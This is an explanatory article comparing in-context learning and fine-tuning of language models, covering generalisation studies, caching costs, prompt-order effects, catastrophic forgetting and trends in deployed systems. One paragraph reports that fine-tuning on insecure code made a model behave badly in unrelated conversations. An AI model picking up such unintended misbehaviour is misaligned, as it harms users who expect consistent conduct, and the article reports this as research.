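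The advantage of in-context learning also depended on the model and the words used in the tests. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash with 8 billion weights did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning. The larger model's in-context accuracy fell considerably when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, so tests with made-up words may understate how well in-context learning works with ordinary text.

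*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) used more natural material, with 75 invented but plausible news items and 375 questions about their consequences. One item announced that mathematicians had defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y)·y. The model then had to work out the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is (3 + 4) × 4 = 28. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights answered well when the news was in their prompts but poorly after fine-tuning on it. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights struggled even with the news in their prompts.

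Fine-tuning can store a fact without making it usable. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) describes models that learn a new fact about which country Sydney is in but cannot use it to name that country's capital. Moving the internal representation of the memorised fact elsewhere in the network immediately improved such answers. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) found that the form of requests in earlier training affects how a model later retrieves a new fact, even when the earlier facts were wrong or unrelated.

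*Latent learning* (2025) relates the difference to a finding in psychology that rats exploring a maze can learn things that are irrelevant to their current goal but useful later. The paper suggests that what a model learns in its weights stays closer to the task and format of the original experience, while retrieving the experience itself, as a memory or as text in a prompt, lets the model use it more flexibly.

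### Fine-tuning on inferences made in context

If a model can draw an inference from its prompt but not from its weights, developers can have it write the inference down and then train on the result. Lampinen and colleagues did this in two ways:

- For each sentence, they asked a model for rephrasings and direct consequences. From "femp are more dangerous than glon", it could produce "glon are less dangerous than femp".
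- For each document, they put the whole training set in the prompt and asked the model to spell out everything that followed from that document in combination with the others.

They then fine-tuned on the original text and the new sentences together. This did about as well as in-context learning on the celebrity reversals and better on many of the other tests. It also helped the smaller Gemini model. Lampinen told VentureBeat that, for example, if a company document describes XYZ as an internal tool for analysing data, this kind of training should help a model answer a question about which internal data-analysis tools exist.

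The added sentences state only what the training set already implied. But the instructions for rewriting single sentences included examples of reversals, so the researchers had partly chosen in advance which inferences to add. The method may help less with questions that nobody anticipated.

Park and colleagues had the model write questions about each news item and answer them with the item in its prompt. They then fine-tuned the model on the questions and answers without the item. In larger models, this method nearly matched in-context learning on the mathematics and coding news. Training on paraphrases was much less effective.

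Leaving the news item in front of each question during training removed almost all of the benefit, an effect Park and colleagues call contextual shadowing. The model can already predict the answer from the item. Without the item, it might give the right answer a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.4. With the item, that probability might be 0.99, for a loss of only 0.01. Gradient descent then has almost no error to correct, so in-context learning prevents the fact from entering the weights. Park and colleagues expect the same problem with textbooks that define a term and then use it. The problem matters less for methods that train with demonstrations in the prompt and provide them again at test time.

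### Choosing between rules that fit the examples

A set of examples usually fits several rules, and a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others is its inductive bias. Suppose red circles and red squares are called "dax" and blue squares are called "wug". A learner that uses only colour would call a blue circle a wug. A learner that judges by overall similarity would be equally likely to choose either name, because a blue circle has the same shape as a red circle and the same colour as a blue square.

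Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, gave transformers problems of this form. Small transformers trained from scratch followed the simple rule when they had learned the examples in their weights, but went by similarity when the examples were in the context. After training on sequences that required rule-based generalization, they became rule-based in context too. Among language models given the examples in context, one with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule, while one with 1 billion relied almost entirely on similarity. The bias of in-context learning therefore depends on pretraining and model size. Chan and colleagues did not fine-tune the language models, so their study does not establish whether the two methods differ within the same language model.

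Confavreux and colleagues compared the methods in one language model, using their task of separating pairs of numbers with a straight line. They rotated the line to measure how the preference for diagonal boundaries develops. When the true line was at 30 degrees, the prompted model's answers implied a steeper one, and at 60 degrees they implied a shallower one. The bias was clearest with few demonstrations but remained visible with 200 per class. The fine-tuned model also did best with horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines, but its answers were less biased toward the diagonal. Qwen and Gemma models had similar biases when prompted.

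Fine-tuning made the model more confident than prompting did with the same examples. The fine-tuned model's activations also kept collapsing into one cluster per label after accuracy had stopped improving. LoRA reduced this collapse without eliminating it. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that discarding information about the inputs could make a fine-tuned model generalise less well. They observed the collapse and the biases together but did not alter the activations to test whether one causes the other.

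### A controlled test with formal languages

With ordinary language, it is hard to control what a model already knows or how far a test departs from the training examples. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. One rule replaces a symbol with either "3 1" or "1 2 3", each with probability ½. A second symbol becomes "6 5" or "6 4 5", and a third becomes "9 8 7" or "8 7". Together, these can produce "3 1 6 4 5 8 7", and further rules combine such pieces into longer strings. The strings have no meaning, the model is very unlikely to have learned the language in pretraining, and a program can check whether any string is valid.

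The researchers gave both methods the same strings without any instructions. To test what a model had learned, they made invalid strings by changing one token in valid ones, then compared the model's loss on the two kinds. Their score, AUC, is the probability that a random valid string has a lower loss than a random invalid one. A model that cannot tell them apart scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. Comparing the two methods' losses directly would be misleading because fine-tuning changes the weights and prompting changes the input, and either can shift the loss on every string.

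The table gives average scores for seven groups of models, covering 18 models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights each. Scores are comparable only within a column, because the fine-tuning column averages over training sets of 1 to 1,024 strings, while the prompting column uses at most 32 strings.

| Models | Fine-tuning | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.78 |
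| OPT | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Gemma | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Pythia | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

With enough strings, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. Prompting results varied much more between models, and newer or larger models did not always do better. With equal numbers of examples, fine-tuning was more accurate in most models, and prompting came close in only a few, including Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

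To test the methods outside the training distribution, Ghosh and colleagues altered the grammar one rule at a time, first changing "1 2 3" to "1 3 2". The two methods did about equally well on strings from the altered languages, and both did well only on the language closest to the original. This kind of generalisation differs from reversal. "B's mother is A" follows from "A is B's mother", but nothing in the original strings implies that "1 3 2" is valid, so learning the original rules perfectly would not lead a model to accept the new ones.

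The researchers compared the methods' inductive biases by checking whether the same strings were hard for both to predict. The correlation between the two methods' losses was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. The methods therefore behaved most alike when both had only partly learned the language.

Prompting was also more sensitive than fine-tuning to the choice of symbols. Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar the same but replaced the digits with letters or with tokens that rarely occur in pretraining. Fine-tuning was hardly affected, while prompting did worst with the rare tokens. This agrees with the drop that Lampinen and colleagues found when they gave celebrities nonsense names.

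### Does fine-tuning rely more on spurious cues?

A spurious cue is a feature that occurs with a label in the training examples but not in general. If most of the shop's messages about lamps happen to be about returns, a model may learn to label every message about a lamp as a return, even a question about a bill. Several researchers have argued that fine-tuned models rely on such cues more than prompted models do.

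Much of the evidence for this came from comparing a prompted GPT-3 with far smaller fine-tuned models. When Mosbach and colleagues compared models of equal size, they found no general advantage for prompting on sentence pairs with many shared words. Their smallest fine-tuned models failed on these pairs, even when more training data improved their accuracy on ordinary ones, but larger fine-tuned models improved on both. When prompted with demonstrations from MNLI, only the largest model did well on the pairs with many shared words, and only with four of the ten sets of demonstrations.

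Ghosh and colleagues add that some studies favouring in-context learning had fine-tuned for only one to five passes through the data. In their own test on MNLI, fine-tuning did better on both familiar and new genres of text. They still recommend prompting for unfamiliar languages because it leaves the model's general abilities intact, although the two methods tied in their formal-language test.

Fine-tuning sometimes teaches a model things nobody intended. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a model on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit posts, and its answers on unrelated political topics moved to the right. The paper attributes this to a shortcut in learning, and gives the same explanation for the earlier finding that training on insecure code can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. A method that blocks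 the shortcut more than halved the political shift. These results don't show that a model prompted with the same data would pick up fewer accidental features. Prompted models also take shortcuts, such as continuing an alternating sequence of labels while ignoring the inputs.

### Which differences hold across studies?

The reversal failure after fine-tuning has the broadest support. Researchers have found it in GPT-3, Llama, Gemini and Gemma models, and the proposed explanation correctly predicts which changes to training reduce it. Park and colleagues found that in-context learning also does better on other consequences of new facts, at least in models large enough to reason about their prompts. Training on inferences written out beforehand can remove much of this advantage, so the advantage comes more from how models are usually fine-tuned than from a fixed limit on what weights can store.

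In-context learning generalises better than fine-tuning in some studies but not others, depending on the size of the model, how thoroughly it is fine-tuned, how familiar the words are, and what the researchers count as generalisation. Studies of facts test whether a model can use what its examples imply, while studies of classification and grammar mostly test whether a learned pattern still works when conditions change. In-context learning is clearly better at using what examples imply, but when learned patterns are tested under new conditions and the comparison is fair, fine-tuning often does as well or better.

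## What does each method cost, and how reliable is it?

Prompting costs almost nothing to set up, but the model has to process the demonstrations again for every query unless the provider stores the results. Fine-tuning requires a training run at the start, but each query then contains only the new case, so it becomes cheaper after enough queries. For a prompt with 500 demonstrations, that happens after about 20 queries at the prices one provider will charge from January 2027, or 200 if the provider stores the demonstrations. As for reliability, prompted models can change their answers when the demonstrations are reordered, while fine-tuned models can lose abilities they had before.

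### How a provider stores demonstrations

In most language models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The keys and values of the demonstrations therefore don't depend on the customer message that comes after them, and the computer can reuse them:

1. For the first query, the model computes a key and a value for every token of the demonstrations, in every attention head. The computer saves these numbers in the key-value cache.
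2. The model then processes the new message. Its tokens need new queries, keys and values, but they attend to the saved ones.
3. When the next customer writes, the computer loads the saved numbers and repeats only the second step.

Prompt caching is the commercial version of this. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a system that checks whether the beginning of a prompt, up to a point the developer marks, matches one it has recently processed. If it does, the system reuses the stored results. If someone has edited the first demonstration, the system has to process everything after it again, because the later keys and values depended on the old text.

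Reusing stored demonstrations still costs money, because the model still has to attend to all of them when it processes a new message. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens of ordinary input for its Claude Fable 5.2 model, $10 per million to process and store tokens, and $0.20 per million to reuse them. A prompt with 50,000 tokens of demonstrations would cost $0.40 each time without caching. With caching, it would cost $0.50 the first time and $0.01 each time after that.

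By default, the cache expires five minutes after its last use. If the shop gets one message every ten minutes, the cache will expire before each new message, and the shop will pay $0.50 per message instead of $0.40. The one-hour cache would be a better choice. It costs $0.80 to fill, but each later message would cost $0.01 as long as no gap between messages exceeded an hour.

### A break-even example

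The number of queries at which the two methods have cost the same is

N = (one-off cost of training) / (extra cost of each prompted query)

Suppose the shop has 500 labelled messages of 100 tokens each, or 50,000 tokens in total. It can put all of them in every prompt or fine-tune the same model on them. Google recommends two to four passes through the data for a classification task of this size, so this example uses three.

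Google Cloud lists fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash at $10 per million training tokens, counting the data once for each pass, so three passes over 50,000 tokens would cost $1.50. From January 2027, the model's input price will be $1.50 per million tokens, or $0.15 for cached tokens. The fine-tuned version costs the same per token as the original on Google's global service, so the only extra cost of a prompted query is the demonstrations. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models, publishes comparable prices for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

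| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Training, three passes | $1.50 | $0.75 |
| Demonstrations in one query, not cached | $0.075 | $0.015 |
| Demonstrations in one query, cached | $0.0075 | $0.0003 |
| Break-even without caching | 20 queries | 50 queries |
| Break-even with caching | 200 queries | 2,490 queries |

Gemini 3.8 Flash's input prices are halved until the end of 2026. If the training price stays the same, the break-even points double to 40 and 400.

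The number of demonstrations cancels out of the formula, because it multiplies both costs. With E passes, a training price p₁ and an input price p₂,

N = E × p₁ / p₂

which for uncached Gemini is 3 × 10 / 1.50 = 20. This holds only if both methods use the same examples. If the shop trains on 5,000 messages and prompts with 500, the break-even points are ten times as high. Trying 15 combinations of settings, as Bornschein and colleagues did, would multiply them by about 15.

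Storage and hosting can matter more than the price per token. If the shop sets up its own cache on Google Cloud, storage costs $1 per million tokens per hour, or $0.05 an hour for its 50,000 tokens. After 30 hours, the shop would have spent as much on storage as on the training run, even if no customer had written. A fine-tuned open model may need its own graphics processors. Fireworks AI charges $8 an hour for an H100, enough to pay for about 25,000 cached queries to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A shop with a few hundred messages a day would never recover that cost.

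Very long prompts can also cost more per token. Anthropic, for example, charges five times as much per token for its small Claude Haiku 5.5 model when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens.

Labelling probably costs more than any of this. At 30 seconds per message, 500 labels take just over four hours. Both methods need those labels in the example, but the shop could instead prompt with only eight demonstrations, which would cost $0.0012 per query on Gemini without caching. The training run would then take 1,250 queries to pay for itself, and it would require 492 more labelled messages than prompting.

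### Caching most demonstrations and choosing the rest

Choosing the demonstrations most similar to each new case often improves accuracy, but it changes the prompt every time, so the provider cannot reuse its cache. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined this method with caching. Their prompts begin with a large, fixed block of cached demonstrations, followed by the 20 demonstrations most similar to the new case and then the case itself.

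One way to estimate the cost is to count the comparisons between tokens that attention has to make. If nothing is cached, a prompt of n tokens takes on the order of n² comparisons. With c cached tokens and m new ones, the number is about cm + m². Suppose a prompt has 200 demonstrations of 100 tokens each and a new case of 50 tokens. Without caching, processing all 20,050 tokens takes about 402 million comparisons. If 180 demonstrations are cached, c is 18,000 and m is 2,050, and the total drops to about 41 million.

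This estimate agrees with the tenfold saving that Golchin and colleagues report for 200 demonstrations. They report a nearly twofold saving for 50. The estimate counts only attention, but customers pay by the token. At Gemini 3.8 Flash's prices, the prompt in this example would cost about a fifth as much as it would without caching.

The researchers tested two versions on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One filled the cached block with random demonstrations. The other grouped the test cases into clusters and cached the demonstrations closest to the centre of each cluster, which requires some unlabelled test cases in advance. On four datasets, both versions matched similarity-based selection wherever that was the strongest alternative, and on some datasets they beat it. Neither version was consistently better than the other.

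Their method also helped when labelled examples were scarce. With only 100 examples for each of three reasoning tasks, the best mixtures beat a prompt containing all 100 by about 3% to 6%. These mixtures could include the same example twice, so repeating a relevant one seems to help even though it adds no information.

### How prompts fail

The measured effect of reordering demonstrations is much smaller in newer models than it was in GPT-3. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 finding that order alone could change GPT-3's few-shot accuracy by tens of percentage points. Li, Wang and colleagues tested 15 newer models, using ten sets of demonstrations in ten random orders each. The standard deviation of accuracy across orders averaged 2.0 points. Replacing the demonstrations with different ones had only a slightly larger effect, 2.3 points.

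The standard deviation of accuracy across orders was 1.6 points for Gemma 3 27B and 2.3 for GPT-5 Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. If accuracy roughly follows a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2.3 points means the best and worst of ten random orders would typically be about 7 points apart. Larger models were generally more stable, but Li and colleagues could not afford to test the full-size GPT-5 or Claude models, so accuracy may vary less for the strongest models than for those tested.

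A developer can search for a good order for the examples in a prompt by testing candidate orders on labelled data. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders found one with over 98% of the best order's accuracy. But the search needed about 250 labelled examples, which a developer could fine-tune on instead. The best order for one set of mathematics problems also did no better than a random order on another set.

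On some tasks, the order of demonstrations matters less as more are added. Golchin and colleagues treated its effect as negligible in many-shot prompts, but Upasani and colleagues still measured changes of 2 to 3 points with thousands of customer questions. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that order had little effect on classification but that accuracy remained unstable on reasoning tasks, where each demonstration includes a worked solution. One possible reason is that worked solutions function more like lessons in a course, where order matters, than like separate reference examples.

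Individual answers can also change while average accuracy stays the same. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reordered prompts of twelve demonstrations and found that the model's average preference for the correct label did not change, but on half of the prompts the preference moved by more than one unit of log odds. A change of one unit turns a 50/50 choice between two labels into 73/27. Two shuffled versions of the shop's prompt could therefore have the same accuracy but sort some customers' messages differently.

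The same experiments suggest that this comes from the attention heads that retrieve labels, which favour demonstrations near the end of the prompt. Other heads, which the paper calls brakes, counteract them. When the researchers disabled 24 of these brakes, the model tended to predict whichever label came last.

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found this bias in GPT-3, which favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt or close to its end. They corrected for it by measuring each label's probability on an input with no content, such as "N/A", and dividing the label's probability on real inputs by that value. Suppose that, with the shop's prompt, the model gives "N/A" probabilities of 0.6 for billing, 0.2 for delivery and 0.2 for returns, and gives a real message 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Dividing gives 0.75, 1.75 and 1.0, so the answer changes from billing to delivery.

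The position of the whole block of demonstrations matters too, according to *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025), which moved the block without changing the order inside it. Developers who use caching have less freedom to move the block, because the demonstrations have to come before anything that changes between queries.

Some open models also become less accurate when the prompt contains more than several hundred demonstrations, and larger models are not necessarily less prone to this. When Upasani and colleagues compared two Llama models on bank customers' questions, the 70-billion-weight model was more accurate at first, but its accuracy fell at the largest prompt size, while the 8-billion-weight model caught up. With worked solutions to graduate-level science questions, the larger model was most accurate with only four demonstrations. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones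 may handle more demonstrations.

### How fine-tuning fails

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge or abilities when a network trains on new data. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) measured it in 19 models by comparing each with the model it was fine-tuned from. Sixteen were popular public models for mathematics or programming. The researchers trained the other three to estimate the nutrients in a meal from an English description.

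Fine-tuning greatly improved the intended skill but lowered scores on general abilities by an average of 33.2 points. The table gives average scores in percent, and its last column shows a remedy in which the original model receives the fine-tuned model's response as input before answering.

| Fine-tuned for | Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with fine-tuned answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Competition problems (AIME 2024) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
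| Mathematics | Following instructions (IFEval) | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Programming | Coding problems (LiveCodeBench) | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Programming | Questions about a conversation (CoQA) | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Nutrition | Recognising that a message is not about food | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |
| Nutrition | Answering in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

One nutrition model responded to "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate. It had probably learned to answer everything with a number while keeping its knowledge of food, so some of the measured loss may be a change in how the model responds rather than a loss of knowledge, though the answer is equally wrong for the user. A model fine-tuned on the shop's three categories might likewise label a job application "returns".

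The remedy uses in-context learning to counter the forgetting caused by supervised training. It kept 92% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94% of the general abilities without further training. The original model seems to weight the response by its usefulness, since its attention to the nutrition model's answers was more than twice as high when the query was about food. However, every query now requires two models. Developers can also limit forgetting during training, for example by mixing in general data or restricting how much the weights change.

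Forgetting is easy to miss because developers usually test the skill they trained. *CapTrack* (2026) found that most studies of forgetting test only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in practice and rarely examine how a model behaves in conversation.

Overfitting is the older problem. After enough passes through 500 messages, a model starts to memorise them, and its loss on new messages rises while its training loss continues to fall. Developers usually guard against this by setting aside some labelled messages and stopping when the loss on those begins to rise. In Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, this validation set is optional, and developers can choose the number of passes and the size of the adapter, which affects how many weights are trained. These choices matter most with few examples. Bornschein and colleagues lost 9.5 points by using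 the same settings for every task, which is several times the typical effect of reordering a prompt today.

### What lasts, what can be undone and what can be inspected

A fine-tuned model retains what it learned without needing the examples in each prompt, but it can be used only while someone hosts it. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company has closed fine-tuning to new users, and existing fine-tuned models will remain available only until it retires their base models. Their owners will then have to train another model on the same examples. A prompt is a text file, so the shop can move it to a new model the same day, although it should test the accuracy again.

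If the staff find that one of the 500 messages has the wrong label, they can correct that line in the prompt. The next query then uses the new version, though part of the cache has to be refilled. In a fine-tuned model, the mistake may have slightly changed every trained weight, and the reliable way to remove it is to train again from the original model. Retraining costs only $1.50 in the Gemini example, so most of the work is in testing the new version. Undoing fine-tuning entirely is simple if the original model is still available. With LoRA, the developer leaves out the added matrices.

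It is hard to predict how a model will use a prompt by reading it, and equally hard to predict the effects of fine-tuning by reading the training data. But a strange answer is cheaper to investigate when the demonstrations are in the prompt. To find out whether one demonstration caused the answer, the staff can delete it and ask again, for at most $0.075 in the example. Testing the same suspicion about a fine-tuned model takes another training run.

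## Is the use of in-context learning growing?

The use of in-context learning is growing if the term includes learning from documents, code and tool results. Prompts have become much longer since 2023, and most of the teams in a detailed 2025 study of working AI systems relied on prompts without changing the model's weights. Growth in the use of demonstrations is harder to establish. Research papers about few-shot learning multiplied in the early 2020s, but code accounts for most of the recent growth in prompt length, and some developers of reasoning models advise against putting demonstrations in prompts.

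### Papers about few-shot learning

In December 2020, the forecasting site Metaculus asked its users how many papers on few-shot learning would appear on arXiv, an online archive of research papers, in a six-month period (Metaculus, 2020). It followed with questions about one year (Metaculus, 2021) and two years (Metaculus, 2021). A fourth question covers seven years and is due to resolve on 31 December 2026 (Metaculus, 2020).

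| Period | Forecasters | Median forecast | Actual count | Papers per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2020 to 14 June 2021 | 74 | 749 | 744 | 124 |
| 14 January 2021 to 14 January 2022 | 37 | 1,787 | 1,671 | 139 |
| 14 February 2021 to 14 February 2023 | 31 | 4,405 | 4,089 | 170 |
| 1 January 2020 to 1 January 2027 | 105 | Above 20,000 | Not yet known | – |

The periods overlap, so the growth rate takes a short calculation. Suppose the number of papers grows by a factor of g every year. If N papers appeared in the year from 14 January 2021, the two years from 14 February 2021 should contain

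N × g^(1/12) × (1 + g)

papers, where g^(1/12) allows for starting a month later. With N = 1,671 and a total of 4,089, g is about 1.38, which means growth of 38% a year. The six-month count fits the same rate. Starting from 744 papers, growth of 38% a year predicts about 1,660 for the full year, very close to the actual 1,671.

The whole field was growing too, but more slowly, so few-shot learning was taking up a growing share of research. Other questions in the same series gave counts of 8,066 papers on natural language processing in the one-year period and 17,199 in the two-year period. For computer vision, the counts were 17,249 and 37,123. The formula gives growth of about 11% a year for natural language processing and 13% for computer vision.

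Forecasting on the seven-year question closed in February 2025. If the number of new papers kept growing by 38% a year, the total would reach about 27,000 by the end of 2026. Growth of about 20% a year after 2022 would be enough for the total to pass 20,000.

We could learn little about in-context learning even from a total far above 20,000. The counts cover the older sense of "few-shot learning", so they include papers on fine-tuning an image classifier with 16 pictures as well as papers on prompting. They might exclude a paper about a model that learns a company's procedures from documents in its prompt, though that is in-context learning. Researchers may also stop naming a method once it becomes routine. Paper counts reflect what interests researchers, and a technique can become common in software long after they have moved on, or never be used outside research.

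### How well forecasters predicted this growth

The few-shot questions were part of a tournament on AI progress that Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk, commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

Prieto looked at where each outcome fell in the range of values that forecasters had considered possible. If they gave a 30% chance to a value lower than the actual one, the outcome was at the 30th percentile. If forecasts are unbiased, outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles. Prieto found no evidence of bias across all 69 questions taken together, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the share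 prices of technology companies, though that error could have been due to chance.

Metaculus's forecasts for the number of few-shot papers were among its more accurate paper-count forecasts. The three outcomes fell at the 48th, 25th and 29th percentiles of its combined forecast. For natural language processing papers, the one-year and two-year counts fell at the 2nd and 3rd percentiles, because forecasters had expected earlier exponential growth to continue, but it slowed.

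The benchmark questions included a test of few-shot learning in the older sense, classifying pictures from a reduced version of ImageNet after one example of each class. Forecasters slightly underestimated the best score for June 2021, expecting 83.0% when the actual score was 84.8%. They overestimated the score for February 2023, expecting 89.9% when the best system trained without extra data scored 86.1%. Prieto's finding therefore holds for the benchmark questions as a group, but not for each one.

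The results could mean that AI systems improved surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention to them grew more slowly, but Prieto saw several problems with this reading. The number of papers posted in six months may depend more on conference dates than on underlying growth. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and do not train AI. Most of the questions also came due before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, a period Prieto thought felt qualitatively different from what followed.

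The forecasts were not very accurate either. Metaculus scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and one that spreads its probability evenly over the permitted range scores zero. The tournament's forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site. That comparison may be somewhat unfair, since many tournament questions closed more than a year before the outcome was known, which is unusual for Metaculus. Studies of working software are a more direct way to find out whether people use a technique than forecasts or counts of papers.

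### Prompting and fine-tuning in deployed systems

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps, often with other software as tools. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on systems in production or in a pilot phase.

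Fourteen of the 20 teams used providers' models without further training. Five used supervised fine-tuning, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts weights to increase a reward and needs no correct answers to copy. Two of the five fine-tuned for every deployment. The other three did so only for business clients with suitable data, when the benefit justified the cost. Four of the five combined their fine-tuned model with one that had not been fine-tuned.

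The teams chose prompting over fine-tuning more for ease of maintenance than for accuracy. Fine-tuning took considerable work, and they had to repeat it when the provider released a new model. Prompts can also break when the model changes, because developers adapt them to one model's behavior. Some teams kept an old model running beside the new one for this reason, but they could revise a prompt without another training run. Two teams also reported that existing models already met their needs.

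Speed was one reason to fine-tune, because a smaller model that has learned a narrow job can respond faster than a large general one. Three of the four teams whose systems had to answer within a fixed time had adjusted a model's weights. A team that maintained computer infrastructure had so many queries that a proprietary model would have been too expensive, so it fine-tuned an open model and ran it on processors the company already owned.

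These interviews are good evidence about why teams choose one method over the other, but poor evidence about how common each is. Pan and colleagues began with teams they knew at large technology companies and expanded from there. Most teams were in the Americas, and the researchers advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence. The 70% figure for prompting comes from the 20 interviews, not the larger survey. One study conducted in 2025 also cannot establish a trend.

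A letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, *when to fine tune and when not to*, estimates that perhaps 75% of the teams its author sees fine-tuning could get good results with simpler techniques such as prompting. If that is right, fine-tuning was still more common than it needed to be. The letter recommends fine-tuning for bringing a small model up to a larger one's performance on a narrow task. For teaching a model new knowledge, it recommends retrieval-augmented generation instead, in which software finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt.

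"Prompting" in these sources covers much more than few-shot prompting. It includes giving a model only an instruction, with no examples to learn from. The 14 teams therefore show how often developers work without changing a model's weights, and at most 14 rely on demonstrations alone.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

OpenAI's advice on fine-tuning has changed quickly. In a 2025 report for businesses, which the software company Tessl quotes, OpenAI compared an ordinary GPT model to an off-the-rack suit and fine-tuning to a tailored one. In May 2026, OpenAI began to close its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to an email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, the company is "winding down the fine-tuning API and platform".

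OpenAI is phasing out new fine-tuning jobs in three steps. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting them from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs.

According to the August 2026 version of its *Deprecations*, OpenAI planned to shut down the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o4-mini on 23 October 2026. It planned to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 5 January 2027 could therefore use the resulting model for nine days, unless OpenAI agreed to provide dedicated capacity for longer.

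Tessl attributes the closure to better general models, which leave less for fine-tuning to improve. This agrees with what two of the teams told Pan and colleagues. However, a provider can also close a service because it is expensive to run, and the closure does not show how many customers wanted it. Google Cloud still sells fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Fireworks AI sells it for open models, so some of OpenAI's former customers may have moved there. The closure will push other OpenAI customers toward prompting, whether or not it suits their task.

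### What fills longer prompts

The best data on prompt length come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to several hundred models from different companies. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed usage records covering more than 100 trillion tokens. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to more than 6,000 in late 2025, and the average response grew from about 150 tokens to 400.

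Programming caused most of this growth. Requests to write, explain or repair code often contained more than 20,000 tokens, while prompts in other categories stayed short and hardly grew. Programming's share of all tokens rose from 11% in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year. The average prompt length can hide this difference between categories. For example, if 15% of requests had 20,000 tokens and the rest had 3,500, the average would be about 6,000, but most users would never have sent a prompt that long.

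Aubakirova and colleagues interpret the change as a move toward prompts that contain a lot of material, such as source code, documents, transcripts or a long conversation. They had no access to the text of the prompts, so they inferred this from the prompts' lengths and categories and the growing use of tools. OpenRouter's users are also not typical of AI users in general. Many are developers, and people who use a chatbot through its own website do not appear in the data.

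A coding agent that reads a project's existing files can adopt their naming conventions, and when a test fails, the error message may lead it to a better second attempt. This counts as in-context learning, but few of the tokens in such files and messages are demonstrations.

Demonstrations can make up a smaller share of prompts without becoming less common if the rest of the prompt gets longer. The shop's eight demonstrations, about 400 tokens in total, would make up 27% of a 1,500-token prompt, 7% of a 6,000-token prompt and 2% of a 20,000-token one. Someone would have to read the prompts to find out whether developers have stopped including demonstrations.

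Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, examined the components of 2,163 prompt templates from open-source software. A template is a fixed text with gaps that the program fills in for each case. The researchers started from a collection of prompts made in January 2024 and kept those from projects with some popularity and recent activity. They then used a language model to mark which of seven components each template contained. The four most common were the instruction, the context, the required output format, and constraints such as a maximum length. Examples were less common than any of these, even though several of the prompt-writing guides the researchers consulted list them as a standard component.

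One of the templates that did include an example asks the model to write a Python function similar to a finished one that looks up the weather. The example includes the annotation and comments that the program needs, and so conveys a format that would be tedious to describe. In some of the accuracy tests described earlier, demonstrations also seemed to help mainly by showing the form of the answer.

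In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) studied a larger collection of 57,640 different prompts, taken from software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They divided the prompts into about 395,000 separate instructions, nearly seven per prompt, and sorted these into 42 kinds, such as assigning the model a role or describing the intended audience. They also found some supporting context in about 89% of prompts. A typical prompt in working software thus seems to consist of several instructions and some material to apply them to.

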